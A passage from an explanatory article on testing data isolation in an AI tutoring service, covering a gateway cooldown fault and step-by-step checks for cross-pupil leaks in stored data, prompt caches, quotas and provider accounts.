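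This remedy also requires the tutoring company to identify each school to the gateway. If all 80 schools use the same gateway key, they still share one cooldown.

The researchers ran all the tests on their own equipment, partly with simulated model servers, so the results do not show how often this happens in real services. They had not yet informed LiteLLM's maintainers when they wrote the paper. They found a similar effect in Kong, another gateway, but only with a type of health check that is off by default. Kong's other health checks restored service after about nine seconds.

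### Tests an integrator can run

The tutoring company can test much of its own separation with invented pupils. Distinctive text, like the marker that Anthropic's staff put in their Slack thread, also works for stored data:

1. Create two test pupils at different schools and a third at the first pupil's school.
2. Give the first pupil a conversation, an uploaded file, an entry in the search index, a saved note and a file in a code container. Put a different invented phrase in each.
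3. Log in as the other two and look for the phrases through the app's search, its export function and questions to the assistant.
4. Search the prompts that the company's server sent to the model as well as the answers. The model may receive a stranger's essay and not mention it.
5. Delete the first pupil's account and repeat the search. Also check whether the provider still lists the files and containers.

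Each phrase is different, so any phrase that turns up shows which store leaked. The third pupil matters because a workspace or cache key for each school does not separate classmates from each other.

In the next test, a tester logged in as the second pupil requests the first pupil's conversation, file and container by their identifiers. The server should refuse each request, even though the company's API key gives access to all three.

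The company can test the cache with OpenAI's count of cached tokens, which is more reliable than response times. The first pupil sends a text of at least 1,024 tokens, the minimum for caching on OpenAI's recent models, and then sends it again. The second reply should show cached tokens. If it doesn't, the text was not cached and the test can't continue. The second pupil then sends the same text. If each pupil has a separate cache key, the reply to the second pupil should show no cached tokens.

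Some faults appear only under load, so the company should have many test pupils send requests at the same time. It should also cancel some requests halfway, because ChatGPT's leak of March 2023 followed a rise in cancelled requests. If 3,000 requests produce no mix-up, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. With a million lookups a day, that rate would mean 1,000 mix-ups a day. The company therefore also needs a permanent check that each returned record belongs to the pupil who requested it.

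The company can test the quotas with two test schools. One exceeds its limit while the testers check whether the other still gets answers, how quickly, and from which region. They should keep checking for a minute after the first school stops, because the gateway faults lasted longer than the traffic that caused them. The company can also cancel a connector token and an API key and measure how long each keeps working.

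All these tests use one customer account, so they can't show whether the provider separates the company from other customers. To check this, the company can open a second account under a separate organisation and repeat the identifier and cache tests between the two, using only its own data. Gu and colleagues similarly used their own accounts for their cache audit. The company should read the provider's rules on security testing first, and repeat the tests whenever it changes its code, its gateway or the platform through which it buys the model.
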